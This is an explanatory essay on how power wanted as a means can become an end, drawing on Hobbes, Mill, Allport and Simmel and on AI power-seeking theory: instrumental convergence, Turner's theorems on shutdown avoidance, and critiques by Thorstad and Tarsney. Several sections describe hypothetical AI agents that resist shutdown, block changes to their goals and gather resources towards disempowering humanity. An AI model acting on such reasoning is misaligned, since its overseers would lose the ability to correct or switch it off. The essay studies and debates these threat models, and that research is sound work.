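# How power sought as a means can become an end in itself, in people, institutions and AI systems

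## What does it mean for power to become an end in itself?

Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whether through money, office, influence over other people or keeping options open. People usually say they seek it for some further purpose. A politician wants office to pass a law, and a charity wants a larger budget to treat more patients. Power has become an end in itself when its holder wants it for no further purpose. Philosophers have described this change for centuries, and psychologists and sociologists began studying it in the twentieth century. Since the late 2000s, AI safety researchers have asked the related question of whether a machine pursuing some objective would gather power along the way, and what it would do with that power once the objective no longer required it.

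### A house, a bank balance, and the difference between reward and value

In this literature, an agent is anything that acts towards goals, including a person and perhaps a group or a machine. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. If a woman is saving money for a house, living in the house is her terminal goal and saving the money is an instrumental one. If someone gave her the house, she would no longer need to save for it.

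Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, has exact terms for this difference. Reward is a number that measures how good the present state or step is in itself. Value is the total future reward the agent can expect from a state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

Suppose the house costs 100,000 and the woman can save 20,000 a year. Each year in the house brings her 10 points of reward, and money in the bank brings her none. She has thirty years ahead of her. If she starts with nothing, she saves for five years and lives in the house for twenty-five, so the value of her position is 250 points. If she starts with 80,000, she saves for only one year, and the value is 290. The 80,000 raises the value of her position by 40 points but yields no reward itself, so it is purely a means.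 Once she owns the house, if she wants nothing else, another 80,000 adds no value and she stops saving.

Now suppose that each 10,000 in the account gives her 2 points a year just by being there. For five years her bank statements look the same as the first saver's, and nobody could tell from them which saver was which. Then the balance reaches 100,000, which gives her 20 points a year. Buying the house would replace those 20 points with 10, so she does not buy it. Conversion is the change from the first set of wants to the second, in which something first wanted as a means comes to be wanted for itself.

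People have no such numbers written down, so for them the arithmetic is only a model. Engineers do write down a reward for a machine, but they use it to adjust the machine's behaviour, and the resulting machine need not have what the reward measures as its goal.

### Four histories behind the same behaviour

A minister might accept office to rebuild his country's hospitals and, fifteen years later, hold the same office with a larger staff and wider powers.

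The hospitals may still need rebuilding. In that case he keeps power because it still serves the goal, and his motives haven't changed. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, uses Aristotle's term "hypothetical necessity" for this relation, in which a means is necessary only given a certain end. Fourie writes about AI systems, where "power-seeking" covers trying to gain and keep influence over the environment, including by keeping options open. Much of the worry about such systems rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different terminal goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental ones. Applied to power, as Thorstad states it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the claim is that a wide variety of agents will find power useful for their goals and will pursue it for that reason. The claim doesn't require any change in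 what such an agent ultimately wants, however dangerous the agent might be.

Or the minister may have come to want the office itself. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry describes a case much like this in *Gradation, Integration, and Mutation*, a chapter from his Gifford lectures. A public servant grows ambitious until the motive of service has lost all its force. Perry would say that a dependent interest, which a person has only for the sake of some other interest, has become independent and may then replace the interest that produced it. The psychologist Gordon Allport used the term functional autonomy for a motive that outlasts its origin in this way. The change can also be for the better, as with Perry's example of a physician who practised for money and came to act out of compassion for the sick.

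It is also possible that nobody's motives have changed. The ministry promotes its staff for closing files and spending the year's budget. Clerks who care about hospitals as much as ever therefore close files, defend the budget and ask for a bigger one, and the ministry grows while the wards decay. Sociologists call it goal displacement when an organisation's rules, survival or growth replace its founding purpose. Perry mentions something close to it, in which collective action that a group first organised to serve a need becomes the group's supreme value. Unlike the clerks, though, the members of that group have come to prize something new, the action itself, so this is conversion in many people at once.

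The last possibility is selection, in which people who always wanted power displace those who did not. This can happen quickly, without anyone's motives changing. Suppose that one in ten entrants to a political party wants power for its own sake, and that these entrants win each promotion at twice the rate of the others. After four promotions, the ratio of people who want power for its own sake to those who do not has risen from 1 to 9 to 16 to 9, so they make up 64 per cent of those at the top.

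These histories require different evidence. Selection and conversion can leave identical people in office, so only records of the same individuals before and after they gained power can distinguish the two. Goal displacement can be identified when the staff change. If the new staff still close the files while the wards decay, the cause lies in the routines.

### When the goal is gone

A simple test of whether someone wants power as a means or for itself is whether they stop pursuing it once their goal is met, abandoned or no longer served by it. A woman who is saving to buy a house stops when she has bought it. She also stops if she decides to live abroad in housing her employer provides, or if the government starts allotting houses by lottery, so that money no longer buys them. A woman who has come to want a large bank balance for its own sake keeps saving in all three cases.

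The test works only if the goal is gone for good and the agent knows it, so it is easy to misapply. Perry cites chimpanzees that had learned to use poker chips to get food from a vending machine, and that would work for the chips and hoard them when the machine was not available. This behavior alone doesn't show that the chips had become an end in themselves, because an animal that expects the machine to come back has good reason to save them.

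A further difficulty is that power is useful for many goals. Someone who keeps saving after buying the house she was saving for may now be saving to travel. To show that power has become an end in itself, an observer has to rule out the other goals it might now serve, and a head of government has many possible goals.

The hardest case is an open-ended goal, one that can always be achieved to a greater degree. Suppose the woman had been saving from the start so that she would never be poor. No balance makes poverty impossible, but each further 10,000 makes it a little less likely. She never reaches the goal or gives it up, and money never stops being useful for it, so none of the three occasions for the test arises, and her bank statements could look the same as a miser's all her life.

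Offering her the goal without the means might still show which one she wants. An insurer could offer to take her whole balance and pay her a secure income until she dies. If she wants security, she has good reason to accept, and if she wants the balance itself, she will refuse. Accepting would be strong evidence that she wants security, but refusing would be weaker evidence that she wants the balance, since she may distrust the insurer.

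### Hobbes, Mill and Acton

In *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness*, Thomas Hobbes defines a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". This definition makes power a means to an open-ended goal. Hobbes adds that some powers, including riches, reputation and friends, are also means to acquire more power, so that power gathers speed as it grows, like a heavy body in motion.

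The next chapter, *Of the Difference of Manners*, contains his best-known line on the subject, that all mankind has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". Hobbes explains this desire mainly by insecurity, though the line by itself sounds like a description of people who love power. Even when a man doesn't hope for greater delight and could be content with moderate power, he seeks more because he cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what he needs to live well. People want to be sure they can always satisfy their future desires, and no amount of power guarantees that.

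The same chapter suggests that many of Hobbes's people would take the insurer's offer. Desire of ease and fear of death, he says, dispose men to obey a common power, and so to rely on someone else's protection instead of their own efforts. They wanted power as a means to safety, and they will give up some of it when someone else keeps them safe. He makes an exception for hardy men who are discontented with their condition and for men who want military command. Both groups, he says, are inclined to keep the causes of war alive.

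Hobbes also recognized that some people want power for its own sake. Later in the first part of *Leviathan*, *Of Man*, he describes people who take pleasure in contemplating their own power and who pursue conquest "farther than their security requires". This nearly matches the test stated above, that the pursuit continues past the point where the goal needs it. Hobbes adds that once such people exist, others who would gladly have stayed within modest bounds must expand as well or lose what they have. A few people who want power for itself can therefore cause a whole population to seek it as a means, and the two groups' behavior looks the same from a distance.

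Hobbes's earlier *Elements of Law* defines power more harshly, as no more than the excess of one man's power over another's, because equal powers cancel out (quoted in Read 1991, *Thomas Hobbes*). If that is right, the race is easier to understand, because a neighbour's gain is one's own loss, and no level of power is enough while anyone else is still adding to theirs.

The fourth chapter of John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*, first published in 1861, gives the classic description of conversion. Mill writes that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and that its only worth is in the things it will buy. People come to want money for itself because they associate it with those things. As evidence, Mill cites the behaviour that the test is meant to detect. He writes that "the desire to possess it is often stronger than the desire to use it", and that the desire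 to possess money keeps growing while the desires it was supposed to satisfy are fading.

Mill says the same of power and fame, except that each brings some immediate pleasure of its own, which money does not. This makes it harder to prove that a means has become an end in the case of power than in the case of money, since a person who enjoyed command from the first day may always have wanted it partly for itself. Even so, Mill thinks the strongest attraction of power is the immense help it gives with every other wish, and that this is why people come to associate it so strongly with the things they want. On his account, power is likely to become an end because it is useful for so many purposes.

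Mill held that people desire nothing but happiness, so he described the miser's money as having become part of the miser's happiness. G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), called Mill's admission a "naked and glaring contradiction" of the claim that people desire only pleasure. Moore has a point against the theory, but Mill's observation about the miser still holds. Whether the miser wants the coins or the pleasure of having them, he keeps hoarding after he has dropped any plan to spend them.

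Mill's distinction between will and desire, later in the chapter, causes more trouble for the test. He argues that will begins in desire but can come under the control of habit, so that people go on doing what they no longer desire, sometimes against their own deliberate preference. A saver who pays in every month only because she always has will carry on after the house is bought, just as the miser does, so carrying on does not distinguish them. Mill's miser, though, is happy when he has money, unhappy when he fails to get it, and wants more each year, whereas we might expect a habitual saver only to repeat what she has always done.

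In *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, thinks that trained AI agents might seek power for its own sake, in addition to any instrumental reasons they have for seeking it. One reader replied that this "still feels like instrumentality", because seeking power would have succeeded so often that the system leaned towards too much of it, even on a problem where the best strategy involved none. Whether that tendency is called a want or a habit, it would appear in tasks where power does not help, and experimenters can build such tasks.

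Lord Acton made a different claim from Hobbes and Mill, and a more famous one: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He wrote it in a letter to Mandell Creighton on 5 April 1887, printed in *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. According to *Power and corruption*, in First Things, Acton had written a critical review of Creighton's history of the papacy for a journal that Creighton edited, and Creighton printed it but objected in private. They disagreed about how historians should judge popes and kings. Creighton favoured a presumption that they had done no wrong. Acton replied that any presumption should be against those who hold power, and should grow as their power grows.

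Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt is about guilt, and it leaves open what powerful people want. A ruler who murders for his faith may still be devoted to it. Acton's next sentence mixes two explanations. He says that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have influence and no authority, and that authority corrupts them further. The first claim would fit selection, where bad people are more likely to become powerful, and the second would fit a change in the person who holds power.

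Earlier in the letter, Acton comes closer to the question of means and ends. He thought Luther's objection to indulgences in 1517 was just and that Rome could have granted the reform. The Catholic divines refused because, in Acton's paraphrase of the papal theologian Prierias, the whole fabric of authority would crumble if they gave up anything the supreme authority had sanctioned. Acton concluded that they sacrificed the tradition of the Church to the credit of the papacy, defending the authority at the expense of its purpose. Prierias might have answered that a Church without authority could save no souls. Saving souls is an open-ended goal, and his conduct in 1517 would look the same whether or not he believed this.

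## Why is power useful for almost any goal?

Mill thought that power attracts people mainly because it helps them get whatever else they want. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied much the same idea to machines, conjecturing that superintelligent AI systems might have an incentive to gain a great deal of power to achieve their goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in 2012. In his version of instrumental convergence, some intermediate aims would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

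Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the aims that Omohundro, Bostrom and others have proposed as useful for almost any goal. The most obvious is survival, since a machine cannot fetch coffee if it has been destroyed. Resources such as money, energy and computing power make an agent more effective at most tasks. Information helps it choose between means, and an agent that gets information for free can always ignore it, so it never expects to be worse off for having it. Better reasoning lets it get more out of the information it has, and keeping its options open lets it delay a choice until it knows more. An agent also has reason to stop anyone changing its final goal, because if it wants as many paperclips as possible, it can expect fewer of them after such a change. Omohundro and Bostrom rarely used the word "power", but Tarsney thinks that many of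 these aims, perhaps all, are forms of it.

Very different goals can give a machine reason to seek power. Alex Turner compares a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, one whose goal is to turn a webcam's pixels blue and one whose goal is to make people look happy. None of these goals includes computing power or survival, yet each gives the machine reason to get more computing power, resist shutdown and keep anyone from rewriting its goal. If the argument is right, an agent needs only a goal and the ability to plan to have such reasons, not a humanlike instinct for power. Critics had replied that machines need not have that instinct, and that the worry came from treating AI systems as if they were people.

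### Power as average achievable value

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to settle this question mathematically. They modelled the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. That probability depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The agent sees the whole state, which in Pac-Man is the game screen.

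A discount rate between 0 and 1, written γ, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is one half, a reward next turn counts half as much as the same reward now, and one in two turns counts a quarter as much. Turner and colleagues asked which actions would be best as they varied the reward function, the rule that gives each state its reward, while keeping the world the same.

Suppose a machine stands at a junction with two doors. The shutdown door switches it off for good. The other leads to a hall with four rooms, and the machine can enter any one of them but cannot come out again. So it can end up in five places, counting shutdown. Each state has a reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

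Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best value an agent could achieve from that state, averaged over many reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, R(s) is the reward it gives to state s, and V*(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve from s under R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot control that reward. The fraction in front turns a total over all future steps into an average per step.

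After shutdown the machine collects the same reward at every step, so the power of that state is the average of one random number between 0 and 1, which is 1/2. In the hall the machine can pick the best of four rooms. The highest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), so the hall has a power of 4/5. An action is power-seeking, compared with another, when it leads on average to states with more power. Taking the hall door is therefore power-seeking compared with taking the shutdown door.

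On this definition, an agent can seek power at one moment and discard it the next. Turner gives the example of a clown who seeks power by stealing millions from organised crime, then discards it by burning the money. It makes little sense to ask whether the clown was seeking power overall.

### Counting the goals

Now suppose the machine cares so much about the distant future that only where it ends up matters. If each of the five places is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a four in five chance that it prefers one of the rooms and must take the hall door to get there. Otherwise, it likes shutdown best and chooses that. The example doesn't assume that the machine wants power or fears being shut down.

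The choice depends on how patient the machine is. A very impatient machine, with γ close to 0, compares only the two states it can reach next, the hall and shutdown. Each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so half of these machines would choose shutdown.

Turner and colleagues avoid assuming that all five places are equally likely to be the favourite by counting the ways to rearrange a reward function's values among them. A sceptic might start with a reward function that favours shutdown, giving it 9 and the four rooms 4, 3, 2 and 1. There are 120 ways to assign those five numbers to the five places. Shutdown gets the 9 in 24 of them, and a room gets it in the other 96. The ratio is the same for any five different numbers, so it doesn't depend on which reward function the sceptic starts from.

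The reason is that whenever shutdown has the highest number, swapping that number with any room's makes the hall door the better choice. With one room, each relabelling that favours shutdown would be matched by one that favours the hall, so the hall would be favoured at least as often as shutdown. With four rooms, each is matched by four, so the hall is favoured at least four times as often.

The general theorem works in the same way. Suppose two actions lead into separate parts of the world, and the larger part contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in the smaller part. Then, at any discount rate, at least as many relabellings of any reward function favour the action that leads into the larger part as favour the other action.

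Few environments are so neatly arranged, so Turner and colleagues also proved a result for agents that care only about their average reward over an endless future. For most relabellings, such agents favour larger sets of long-run outcomes over smaller ones. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so they tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

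The action that brings more power is not always the best one. In a small environment described by Turner and colleagues, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going north-east leads to a state with a power of 2/3. Yet when rewards are drawn at random, north is optimal only a third of the time, because for most goals it is a detour. Turner gives a similar example about travel. Someone who has to reach a random spot on Earth will usually do best to drive to the nearest airport first, but someone with a private jet that can take off from anywhere has no reason to go there.

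Turner and colleagues wrote that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. Real agents rarely see the whole state of the world, and trained systems rarely act optimally. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted agents would pile up resources at everyone else's expense.

### Agents that choose badly

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumption that agents choose optimally. They argue that the key property is retargetability, which means roughly that changing a decision procedure's settings, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another.

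A clumsy machine in the two-door world shows why this is enough. Suppose it reaches its favourite place 60 per cent of the time and each of the other four 10 per cent of the time. If its favourite is one of the rooms, it takes the hall door 90 per cent of the time. If its favourite is shutdown, it takes the hall door 40 per cent of the time. It is therefore more likely to take the hall door for four of the five goals, and averaged over all five it does so 80 per cent of the time, as often as a perfect chooser. A machine that always took the door on its left would show no such tendency, because its goal would not affect its choice.

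Turner and Tadepalli extend the idea to decision procedures that range from optimal choice to random choice to choice informed by learning, and they discuss a learned policy in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They also show that an environment with more symmetries gives agents a stronger incentive to seek power, a question the earlier paper had left open. In a toy world with shutdown and three other states where an agent could stay, the earlier theorem showed that at least half the relabellings of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli raise this to at least three-quarters. They suggest that in a game with as many endings as Pac-Man, perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best to die at once.

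Turner later rejected a common reading of his own result. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his plain-language post explaining the theory. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He said it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. The theorems about optimal policies assume that the agent is trying to get reward, but a trained machine may have a different goal. If it does, we can infer little from the share of reward functions that favour power about the share of trained machines that will seek it.

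Turner thinks the follow-up paper treats reward more realistically. But it also counts settings, and we can predict how machines will behave from such a count only if we know something about which settings are likely.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are often conflated. The first, goal realization, is that certain things, including power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, goal pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The third, catastrophic goal pursuit, adds that they would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Bostrom's thesis moves from the first claim to the second in a single sentence, but the argument for existential risk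 depends on the third.

Thorstad uses himself as a counterexample to the inference. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might sometimes compromise on these values, but he would not abandon them all for a large gain. Most people pursue some money and influence, but very few want to run the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not only because they expect to fail. So even if power would help an agent achieve one of its goals, we need to know what else the agent cares about before we can say how far it will go to get power.

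He thinks the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not close this gap. Their main result about shutdown explains why an agent that was already trying to disempower people might resist being switched off, but not why it would be trying to disempower them in the first place. Power in their sense is just a good position from which to achieve one's goals, so an agent could seek it in order to benefit humanity or protect whales.

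His Dreamland example challenges how the argument counts states. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If the shutdown door in the two-door world led to sixteen sheep-counting states, Dreamland would contain sixteen of the twenty places a machine could end up. If each is equally likely to be the favourite, the same theorem that implied most machines would avoid shutdown now implies that four in five would put themselves to sleep in Dreamland rather than choose the hall.

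A defender could accept that conclusion, but then engineers could easily remove the danger by giving their machines a Dreamland to go to. Or the defender could say that a sensible agent would value all the ways of counting sheep about the same, because they are so alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for that answer, but he points out that a defender who gives it has given up the counting argument, because if sixteen dream states amount to one outcome, we first need a reason to count the four rooms as four.

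The defender can reply that real-world outcomes differ in ways that agents plausibly care about, such as who is alive and what gets built, while sheep-counting states do not. This is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about what agents are likely to care about, which the theorems were meant to avoid.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on relabellings of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would describe a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of relabellings that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, writing that some relabellings are likelier than others because designers usually try to specify a good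 reward function. But they added that it may be hard to specify a reward function that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

### Random desires and incomparable kinds of power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what follows if an agent's desires are chosen at random. He found some convergent aims, which according to Thorstad may include a preference for keeping options open, but Gallow does not count power-seeking among them. Disempowering humans might close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent that leans towards preserving an option also need not make that option as secure as possible. Gallow also warns that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, the claim that power is useful is true by definition and uninteresting.

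Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the thesis. He too gives his agents random goals, and he assumes that they maximise expected utility, meaning they choose whatever gives the best average result by their own standards. On his account, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. In the simplest case, the agent can do everything from the stronger position that it could do from the weaker one, and more. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the stronger position. Survival usually fits this pattern, because an agent that stays alive can do nothing and get roughly the result that its death would have brought. If the stronger position widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

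A stronger position rarely keeps open every possibility that a weaker one does, since most choices close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney therefore looks at cases where only a relabelled copy of the weaker position's range fits inside the stronger one's. The agent is then at least as likely to choose the stronger position as the weaker one, and more likely if the copy fits inside with room to spare on every side.

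He also proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are five possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other four equally likely. In the other, it can give any one outcome a probability of 3/7 and the others 1/7 each.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: four outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 6/7 |
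| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, four worth 0 | 1/4 | 3/7 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants the best chance of the one good outcome. Neither position is simply more powerful, and nobody can predict which one an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

This problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no agent of the kind Tarsney considers could do better by its own standards. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. He concludes that the thesis predicts more if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and much less if they live among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they want.

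Gaining power does not always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

### What the defenders need

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who defends the worry about power-seeking AI, does not rest it on convergence alone. His argument, as Thorstad sets it out, has six premises about the world by 2070:

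1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered.
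6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Convergence supports Carlsmith's premises about the difficulty of alignment and about power-seeking. The power-seeking premise requires only that some misaligned systems seek power, whereas Thorstad's catastrophic goal pursuit concerns a wide range of intelligent agents. Carlsmith's premise could therefore hold even if most AI systems would not pursue their goals catastrophically. Tarsney similarly argues that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about, though he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

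Defenders can also reply that Thorstad doesn't rob the bank because he has scruples, and that whether a machine would have them is the question in dispute. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, so a very capable planner might not care about fairness or the law.

Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous, a system would have to give human disempowerment far too little weight, or value some other goal so highly that it outweighed everything else, and he sees no good argument that training will produce either. Stuart Russell had imagined a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible that gave everyone tumours to run trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far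 from the best, and it refused on moral grounds. This is evidence that such a model understands the objection, but weak evidence of how a system would act if it could gain real power, since a model can describe a moral objection correctly without acting on it.

### Spending power

Even if the defenders are right on every point, the agents in these theories want power only as a means. In the two-door world, a machine that wants to be in one of the rooms first goes through the hall door, where its power is 4/5. Then it enters its room and can never leave, so its power drops to 1/2, the same as it would have been after shutdown. Turner compares agents of this kind to consumers, who earn money in order to spend it.

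Suppose the machine could also stay in the hall forever, with all four rooms still open to it. The hall would then be a sixth place to end up, and if each place were equally likely to be the favourite, only one machine in six would stay there. The others that pass through the hall give up their options when they enter a room. The machine that stays behaves like a miser, but the hall was its favourite from the start.

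The theory does not explain how an agent that seeks power as a means could come to want it for its own sake. Turner and colleagues hold the reward function fixed while the agent acts, and Tarsney assumes that his agents are certain their utilities will never change. Tarsney does mention that an agent might want power for its own sake, but only as a preference it might already have, and one that is no more likely than an aversion to power if we know nothing about the agent. Neither model allows for the change in Mill's miser, who first wanted money for the things it buys and later wanted the money itself.

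## How does a means turn into an end in a human mind?

Mill thought misers come to love money because they associate it with the things it buys. Later writers proposed explanations of how this happens, and experimenters have tested some of them on rats, students and simulated agents.

### Motives that outlive their origins

Gordon Allport coined the term functional autonomy while attacking two schools of psychology that traced every adult motive to a few inborn ones. William McDougall derived both a collector's passion for bric-a-brac and an old man's philanthropy from the parental instinct, and psychoanalysts derived countless interests from sex. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) agreed that adult motives start from such early needs. But he held that they stop depending on those needs as a person matures, and that any bond left over is "historical, not functional".

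His 1961 definition is stricter. As Tarabay and Teunisse (2020) quote it, the tensions behind an autonomous motive must not be "of the same kind" as those it developed from. By this definition, a rich man who began saving because he feared poverty has an autonomous motive only if he keeps saving after he has lost that fear.

Allport began with everyday cases, such as a sailor who first goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker, and misses the sea more as the years pass. A young mother who didn't want her child looks after it because she fears the neighbours and the law, then comes to love it so much that she stands by it when it grows up to be a criminal. A businessman who has been secure for years works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, for the sake of his plans. "What was once an instrumental technique becomes a master-motive," Allport wrote. In each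 case the pursuit continues after its original purpose has gone, which is the test given in the opening section. But Allport describes types of people rather than particular individuals, and says only that the sailor "may have" learned to love the sea this way, so it's also possible that he loved it from his first voyage.

The animal experiments Allport cites are better controlled. Willard Olson twice put collodion, a solution that dries to a film, on rats' ears, four days apart, which made the rats scratch and clean them. From then on they made more cleaning movements than untreated rats. A month after the first application they still made many, although no irritation was visible under a microscope. In another experiment, rats that had learned a long, difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a short, easy one. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed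 it when full. Allport also cites factory workers who sped up to earn a bonus and kept up the pace after the bonus ended.

All of this behaviour outlasted its original reason, but Allport also needs evidence that it came to be wanted for its own sake. A rat may scratch out of habit without wanting to, just as Mill's habitual saver deposits money every month without caring about the balance. The workers may have hoped the bonus would return. Allport noted that Olson's experiment did not settle whether the scratching was permanent.

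A more basic complaint is that "functional autonomy" names the change without explaining how a motive becomes independent of its origin or predicting which motives will. McDougall had already made a version of this complaint about Robert Woodworth's idea that "mechanisms may become drives", which Allport was developing. If skills can turn into motives, McDougall asked, why don't the most practised skills become the strongest motives? People walk and get dressed every day, but usually for some other purpose.

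Allport accepted the objection and changed the theory. He now said that a skill is its own motive only while a person is still learning it. Someone learning to drive is eager to drive, for example, but once experienced, they drive to get somewhere. Scholarship, art and craftsmanship continue to motivate people because nobody ever fully masters them. He supported this with experiments in which people remembered interrupted tasks better than completed ones and returned to them despite opposition. When Ghibellini and Meier pooled the experiments in 2025, they found no general memory advantage for interrupted tasks, but people did tend to resume them.

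This revision comes closest to predicting which means will become ends. A house purchase can be completed, so saving for one should go back to being only a means, but power can always grow, so its pursuit could sustain itself indefinitely. However, someone who still wanted power only as a means to an open-ended goal would behave the same way. Allport also still could not explain how one motive gives rise to another. In 1937 he could reasonably answer that the physiology of conditioning was no better understood.

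### Attention and long chains of means

In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), the German sociologist Georg Simmel proposed a process that begins with people's limited attention. Someone who is hungry and standing under an apple tree only has to pick an apple. Someone who must train for a job, find one, earn wages and go shopping before he can eat will train badly if he thinks about dinner throughout. Simmel concluded that people often serve their final purpose best by treating the next means as though it were the final purpose. The longer the chain of means, the more of their lives they spend doing this, and the easier it is never to return to the original purpose.

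Simmel thought that modern life lengthened the chains of means people use to reach their ends, and that money was the extreme case of a means becoming an end. A hammer is made for a particular purpose, but money has no use of its own and can serve many purposes. Money also cannot disappoint its owner, because it has no hidden qualities, whereas almost anything he buys with it may turn out worse than he hoped. Simmel saw the miser's avarice as a form of the will to power. The miser enjoys knowing that he could spend his money on anything it can buy, and he keeps that power only as long as he doesn't spend it.

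Simmel relied on observation and history rather than experiment, but his account can be tested. If people pursue a means because they have lost sight of its purpose, reminding them of the purpose should make them pursue the means less. A minister who sought office to build hospitals, and had merely lost sight of that goal, would be embarrassed by the reminder and go back to building them, but it would make no difference if he had come to want the office itself. Lost attention can therefore explain why someone overshoots a goal, but a means becoming an end requires something more, such as a change in how much the person values the means.

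### A token and its stored value

Psychologists call food a primary reinforcer, because it strengthens whatever behaviour produces it without any prior training. A token that an animal can exchange for food becomes a secondary reinforcer: the animal will learn to work for it, as chimpanzees did for poker chips in the experiments that Perry cited. Temporal-difference learning, a method that the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out in 1988, gives one exact account of how this could happen. After each step, the learner corrects its stored estimate of the value of the state it has just left:

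V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the stored value of state s, r is the reward received on leaving it, and s′ is the state that follows. As before, γ is the discount rate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each new experience moves the stored value. The expression in square brackets is the error in the learner's last prediction.

Suppose a chimpanzee hasn't yet learned to value tokens, so the value of holding one is 0. It exchanges a token for food worth 10 points of reward, and the trial ends, so V(s′) is 0. With α at 0.5, the new value is 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. After the second exchange it is 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5, and after the third it is 8.75.

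Now the food becomes worthless. Perhaps the chimpanzee eats some of it in another room, falls ill and can no longer stand the taste.

| Event | Reward | Stored value of a token afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First exchange | 10 | 5 |
| Second exchange | 10 | 7.5 |
| Third exchange | 10 | 8.75 |
| Food becomes worthless, no exchange | none | 8.75 |
| First exchange for worthless food | 0 | 4.38 |
| Second exchange for worthless food | 0 | 2.19 |
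| Third exchange for worthless food | 0 | 1.09 |

The token keeps its value despite the illness, because the rule corrects a state's value only when the learner passes through that state. Tokens stay as attractive as ever until the chimpanzee hands one over and gets something it doesn't want. Researchers call such a value "cached", meaning the learner looks it up instead of recalculating it.

A cached value can also spread after the reason for it has gone. Suppose the keeper installs a new lever that delivers tokens while the exchange is shut. Pressing the lever brings no food, so r is 0, but it leads to a token with a stored value of 8.75. If γ is 1, the value of being at the lever rises from 0 to 4.38 after one press and to 6.56 after two. The chimpanzee is learning to press the lever for tokens, even though it would refuse to eat the food they can be exchanged for.

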